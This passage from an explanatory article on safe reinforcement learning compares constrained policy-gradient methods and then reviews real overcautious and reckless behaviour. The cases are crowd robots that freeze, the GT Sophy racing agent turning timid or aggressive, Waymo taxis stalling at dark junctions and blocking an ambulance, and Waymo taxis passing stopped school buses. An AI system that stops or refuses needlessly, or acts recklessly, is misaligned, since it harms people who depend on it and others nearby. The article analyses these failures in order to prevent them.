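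The theorem about finite problems requires the policy with the highest return to be infeasible, and here that policy is feasible. Fan and colleagues state this condition clearly, but a designer usually can't check it in advance. An ordinary Lagrangian method doesn't require this check, because its multiplier falls to zero when the highest-return policy is feasible, and the update then maximises return alone.

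Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on one task, level 1 of the Goal task with the Point robot, against CRPO and ESPO, a method that adapts its updates to the angle between the gradients. BSPG had the highest return and a cost close to the limit, while the other two methods had costs well below it. This is surprising for CRPO, because it updates the policy to increase return whenever the policy is feasible, and its cost hovers around the limit when it controls a car. Noisy gradients or weak exploration could explain the difference, as they could for other methods that produced overly cautious policies.

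Fan and colleagues make no general claim from this single task. They also score the methods by how close cost is to $d$, which measures unused allowance well, but BSPG directly optimises this measure. Aiming exactly at the limit also leaves little margin for error. If the agent underestimates its cost by 5 units, BSPG will steer the true cost to about 5 units above $d$.

### Joint improvement again

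In 2026, the idea of improving return and safety together returned with stronger guarantees. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, replace expected cost with a measure of risk, $F$, between 0 and 1. Each state $x$ has an unsafety score $s(x)$, which is zero if the state meets all the constraints and grows with the size of any violation. The risk then satisfies

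$$F(x)=s(x)+\gamma\,\big(1-s(x)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is the next state. If $s$ could only be 0 or 1 and nothing were random, $F$ would be $\gamma^N$, with $N$ the number of steps until the first violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps away would give a risk of 0.37, and one 10 steps away would give 0.90. The agent thus gets a warning before anything has gone wrong, which a sparse cost doesn't provide.

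When the gradients for return and risk conflict, CCPO projects them as PCRPO does, but weights each projection by the inverse of its length. The resulting step bisects the angle between the original gradients, so its direction, unlike that of PCRPO's step, doesn't depend on the units of return or risk. A very short risk gradient also can't shorten the whole step the way a short cost gradient does in MGDA.

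Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a fixed step size below a certain bound, every update under conflict raises return and lowers risk. They also prove that the policy reaches nearly minimal risk in a finite number of updates. Joint improvement is impossible when the gradients are exactly opposed, because both projections are zero and no small step improves both quantities to first order. The projected step can't move such a policy to low risk, so guaranteeing low risk requires either a separate rule for this case or an assumption that excludes it.

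CCPO's goal also differs from that of the constrained problem, because it aims to minimise risk instead of allowing a fixed amount. This suits emergency braking better than a task where some cost is acceptable.

Emergency braking is the main test. Unlike most problems used in this field, it is simple enough for convex optimisation to find the true optimum, which allows a direct check for excessive caution. CCPO satisfied the constraints from every state that Hao and colleagues evaluated, and its average gap to the optimum was 1.05 percent. The other constrained methods had larger gaps or broke the constraints. On four harder control tasks, where no exact optimum is available, CCPO had few violations and competitive returns.

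So a method based on joint improvement can get very close to the best safe policy. This result is consistent with the case against MGDA, because CCPO uses a more informative safety signal and removes the effect of gradient length. A small braking problem also has fewer poor stationary points than a task in which a robot must first discover what earns reward.

COX-Q uses its variant of MGDA only for exploration and updates the policy with a Lagrangian method. If the gradients with respect to an action are opposed, the adjustment is zero and the agent explores less in that state. The policy still changes because the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over the limit. This seems a sensible use of MGDA, since a zero step reduces exploration without ending training.

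### Choosing the trade-off

A method can also aim for the Pareto front and use the cost limit to choose where on it to stop. Ma, Ji and Gao do this in a separate stage of training, as described earlier. Ye and Liu's Pareto navigation does it in a single procedure, for multi-objective problems in general. The user supplies a second criterion for choosing the point. Far from the front, the method considers only steps that improve every objective and picks the one that best serves this criterion. Near the front, it follows the criterion without requiring every objective to improve.

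So whether it escapes from the racer's position depends on the criterion. Using the squared distance from the limit, $(C-d)^2$, would slow the car from speed 3.5 to 1 and speed up a car that starts at 0.5. It wouldn't move a parked car, because the criterion's gradient is $2(C-d)$ times the gradient of cost, which is zero when the car is parked. Penalising only violations would leave every cautious policy unchanged.

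LP3, a method by Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, learns the trade-off between reward and cost during training. While the racer is over the cost limit, the weight on cost grows until the policy changes to bring the cost down. Kim and colleagues warn that LP3 changes the policy and the weights at the same time, as a Lagrangian method does, so an error in one can cause errors in the other.

Kim and colleagues' experiments give this concern some support. In the Safety Gymnasium tasks, LP3 broke a limit at least once, while CoMOGA never did. LP3 also took about 24 hours to train on the single-robot Goal task, compared with 17.5 for CoMOGA. But LP3 matched CoMOGA on the four-legged robot. Kim and colleagues also designed CoMOGA and chose the settings for both methods.

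All of these methods can start from an infeasible policy. They differ in whether they move away from a stationary policy that violates the limit, and in how else they can fail. The table covers the case where the cost or risk gradient is nonzero at that policy.

| Method | Leaves a stationary policy over the limit? | Remaining weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | Yes, with cost steps | Keeps crossing the limit | Proof for finite problems; stayed well below the limit in one robot task |
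| PCRPO | Above its band, yes; inside it, only as the band shrinks | Stalls at the edge of a fixed band | Learning curves on walking and running tasks |
| CoMOGA | Yes, with recovery steps | Stalls when rewards conflict | Met all limits on two walking robots and four navigation tasks |
| BSPG | Yes, in proportion to the excess | Uses up the cost allowance even when this lowers return | One navigation task |
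| CCPO | Not with its projected step alone | Minimises risk instead of using an allowance | 1.05 percent average gap in emergency braking |
| COX-Q | Yes, through its multiplier | Explores less when action gradients are opposed | Several Safety Gym tasks |
| Pareto navigation | Only if the criterion penalises the violation | Depends on the user's criterion | Designed for general multi-objective problems |
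| LP3 | Yes, as the weight on cost grows | Policy and weights can destabilise each other | Matched CoMOGA on one walking robot; broke a limit in navigation |

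## Overcautious and reckless behaviour in robots, racing agents and road vehicles

Robots in crowds, a racing agent and driverless taxis have each behaved overcautiously or recklessly, the two errors in the claim by Zhou and colleagues. Nothing in the accounts by their developers or by regulators suggests that MGDA or another Pareto gradient method was the cause. The cases are still useful because they show the effects of these errors outside a benchmark, and because several began with a wrong prediction or a badly chosen penalty.

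### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied robots that must cross a crowd without hitting anyone. The robots used a planner rather than a policy learned from return and cost. The planner predicted where each pedestrian would go, then searched for a path that avoided them all. Once the crowd became complex enough, the planner rated every forward path unsafe, and the robot stopped or made unnecessary detours, which Trautman and Krause called the "freezing robot" problem.

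The planners predicted each person's movement separately, as if nobody would react to the robot. Suppose two people walk towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, one 1 metre from the left wall and the other 1 metre from the right. If the planner allows each of them to drift up to 20 centimetres sideways per second, after five seconds each person's possible positions cover half the corridor's width. The planner then finds no free path, although the two people are 2 metres apart.

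Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, so more accurate predictions would do little to solve it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even with everyone's exact path, a robot will take a highly evasive route if its planning doesn't account for people's cooperation. For example, if four people walk abreast in the same corridor with gaps of 50 centimetres between them, a robot 60 centimetres wide can't fit through, even if it predicts their present course perfectly. Real pedestrians would each move over by a few centimetres to let it pass.

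Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths together. They used *interacting Gaussian processes*, which assign a probability to each combination of paths and make combinations with near-collisions unlikely. A path on which two people step aside for the robot can then be quite probable, so the planner can choose it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues extended the model to people with several possible destinations and tested the effect of cooperation in 488 runs through real crowds. A later version, tested on recordings of crowds, was competitive with human pedestrians in both safety and efficiency.

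Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, designed a robot that predicts where it is likely to freeze or be a nuisance and steers around that area. They combined this with a collision-avoidance policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, and report that the robot froze over 80 percent less often than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios.

A robot that freezes among pedestrians overestimates the cost of moving, and a new update rule would not correct that. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) can produce the same behaviour, leaving a car parked even when the cost estimates are exactly right, because the cost gradient is zero. A better model of pedestrians would not help in that case.

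### Collision penalties in Gran Turismo

The racing agent is closer to the methods compared so far because it learned from rewards and penalties. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained to race against people in a PlayStation game. The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining on opponents, and lost reward for leaving the track, touching walls and colliding with other cars. Its reward was the sum of these terms with hand-tuned weights, and there was no cost limit, so this was a fixed-penalty method.

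The agent made both errors during development, depending on the penalties and on the opponents it trained against.

| Training set-up | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reward for progress, none for passing | Followed fast opponents without trying to pass |
| Collision penalties that tried to assign blame accurately | Much too aggressive |
| Some collision penalties removed | More aggressive |
| Larger penalty for every collision, on the fastest track | Very timid |
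| Only the game's built-in drivers as opponents | Too aggressive |
| Aggressive opponents | Less competitive |

Human judges called stewards penalise drivers for unfair contact, but the rules are ambiguous and depend on context. Wurman and colleagues first tried to copy these judgements in the reward. The resulting policies were too aggressive, so they penalised every collision, whoever was at fault, and added extra penalties for contact that stewards would probably punish.

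On the Sarthe circuit, where cars exceed 300 km/h, a general collision penalty was not enough, because raising it made the agent overcautious. The researchers therefore added a penalty for specific kinds of contact, such as hitting another car from behind on a straight. The agent could then race close to other cars without a larger penalty for every accidental touch. The choice of which events to penalise mattered as well as the size of the penalty, and a method that only adjusts a single multiplier on total cost can't change which events are penalised.

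In the last two rows of the table, the agent became reckless or less competitive depending on who it raced against. The reward was the same, so penalties don't explain the difference.

Wurman and colleagues used a Pareto front to choose among saved policies, not to compute updates. They saved thousands of policies and kept those with the best trade-offs between lap time and measures of collisions and leaving the track. After further tests, a committee chose a few finalists, and test drivers raced against them before the final choice.

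The chosen agents beat a team of four leading human players by 104 points to 52, but received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe. One of their cars started that race in first place, collided with a human driver at the first tight bends, fell to last place and then recovered to win.

### Taxis that stopped

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also waited for a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was smaller. The waiting came from a procedure Waymo had set up, so it isn't evidence about a training method.

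Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that requests far exceeded their usual number from about 5 pm, so answers took longer and some cars stood at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its 829 vehicles in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. The total includes some ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for permission. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

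*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), the city's filing in the same proceeding, shows the harm more clearly. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven reports described stopped Waymos blocking public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

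*NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found a pattern of such interference and demanded that manufacturers fix it.

### Taxis that did not stop

Waymo's cars had also made the opposite error. US drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that drove past stopped buses. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes and that Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. In one case, a car drove past while a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the Austin school district quoted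 in Government Technology.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers Waymo driving software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. This suggests that the August release introduced the fault. The report contains no information about whether Waymo trained the software on a trade-off between progress and safety, so the case can't be attributed to any of the methods above.

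The update may not have solved the problem. Waymo finished installing it by 17 November, but Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA later opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the incidents had occurred after the update.

No collision occurred in the cases that led to the recall. A cost signal that counted only collisions would have been zero for all of them, so a gradient estimated from those trips would have contained no information about the danger.

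### Standing still can be dangerous

Most of the examples and benchmarks so far give a motionless agent a cost of zero. That is plainly wrong for a taxi stopped in front of an ambulance, because a cost computed from the taxi's own collisions wouldn't include the harm to a patient elsewhere.

Hesitation can cause collisions too. Fortune (2025) reported that during the power cut some Waymos stopped in the middle of junctions, and other cars had to swerve around them. Wurman and colleagues describe a similar problem in racing, where a human driver may brake slightly earlier than the agent expects and the agent then hits the car from behind. The stewards penalise the agent, although the other driver's caution contributed to the crash.

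A two-legged robot needs constant small corrections to remain upright, so it can't stay safe by doing nothing. In PCRPO's walking task, however, cost measures only motor effort, so a robot that switched off its motors and collapsed would incur no cost while it lay on the ground.

Correcting the cost signal can change where MGDA stops. Take the one-parameter vehicle example again, with the same return and limit. Suppose that slow cars obstruct traffic, and that the cost is really

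$$C=(\theta-1)^2$$

at every speed $\theta$, not only above 1. The parked car now has a cost of 1, four times the limit. Its gradients are $g_R=4$ and $g_C=2$, which point the same way, so MGDA makes it accelerate. It approaches speed 1, where the cost is zero. The best feasible speed is still 1.5, so the update rule remains too cautious. But the car no longer stays parked, and the only thing that changed was the cost.

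Penalising a vehicle for every second it stands still would be a poor solution, because it would give a taxi a reason to drive past a stopped school bus. Stopping is correct behind the bus but harmful in front of an ambulance, so the penalty has to depend on what the vehicle is blocking and for how long.

### Rare events and the average

A limit on average cost alone can allow severe events, even when the cost signal is accurate. In Safety Gym's 1,000-step episodes, a policy that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode has an average cost of 25. So does a policy that takes none in 97.5 percent of episodes and is unsafe at every step in the rest. Both are therefore feasible under the usual limit.

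Averaging only the worst 5 percent of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk, can distinguish the two policies. The first scores 25 and the second scores 500. A designer could limit this measure as well as the overall average.

Tests can also miss constraint violations caused by rare accidents. Suppose a delivery robot has an ordinary cost of 20 per run, and one run in 1,000 has an accident that adds 10,000. Its true average cost is 30, above a limit of 25. But a test of 500 runs has about a 61 percent chance of including no accident, in which case the measured cost would be about 20 and the robot would pass.

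Failures that happen together are especially easy to miss. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. If every other day of the year had six incidents, that day would raise the daily average to only about 6.1. But the incidents were worse because they coincided. For example, if remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive, 600 cars are waiting after an hour. A new request then takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue, a delay that tests of one car at a time would never reveal.

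According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the stopped robotaxis blocked others, and clearing them may be difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent. The crowd planners similarly treated each pedestrian as independent.

### Checks before trusting a policy

An engineer with a policy trained on return and cost can check for most of these problems before using it:

- Measure the return and cost of an agent that does nothing. If its cost is zero, look for situations where its presence would harm someone. If the trained policy earns little more, train again with a looser limit, since a very strict one can stop an agent from learning at all, as it did with the robot hand trained by CPO.
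- Estimate both gradients from a large batch of runs at the end of training. If they are opposed, the policy may have settled at a trade-off that the designer didn't choose. If the cost gradient is close to zero, check whether the runs included any dangerous situations.
- Compare the average cost with the limit over several training seeds, then examine the worst runs separately. If no severe event occurred in $n$ independent runs, its probability could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 500 runs, that is 0.6 percent.
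- Test the agent among people or vehicles that react to it, including some that brake early or refuse to give way. For a fleet, also test many copies during the same power cut or network failure.
- After correcting one error, test again for the other. Waymo's response to the power cut was an update to let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", so the tests for such an update should include stopped school buses as well as dark signals.
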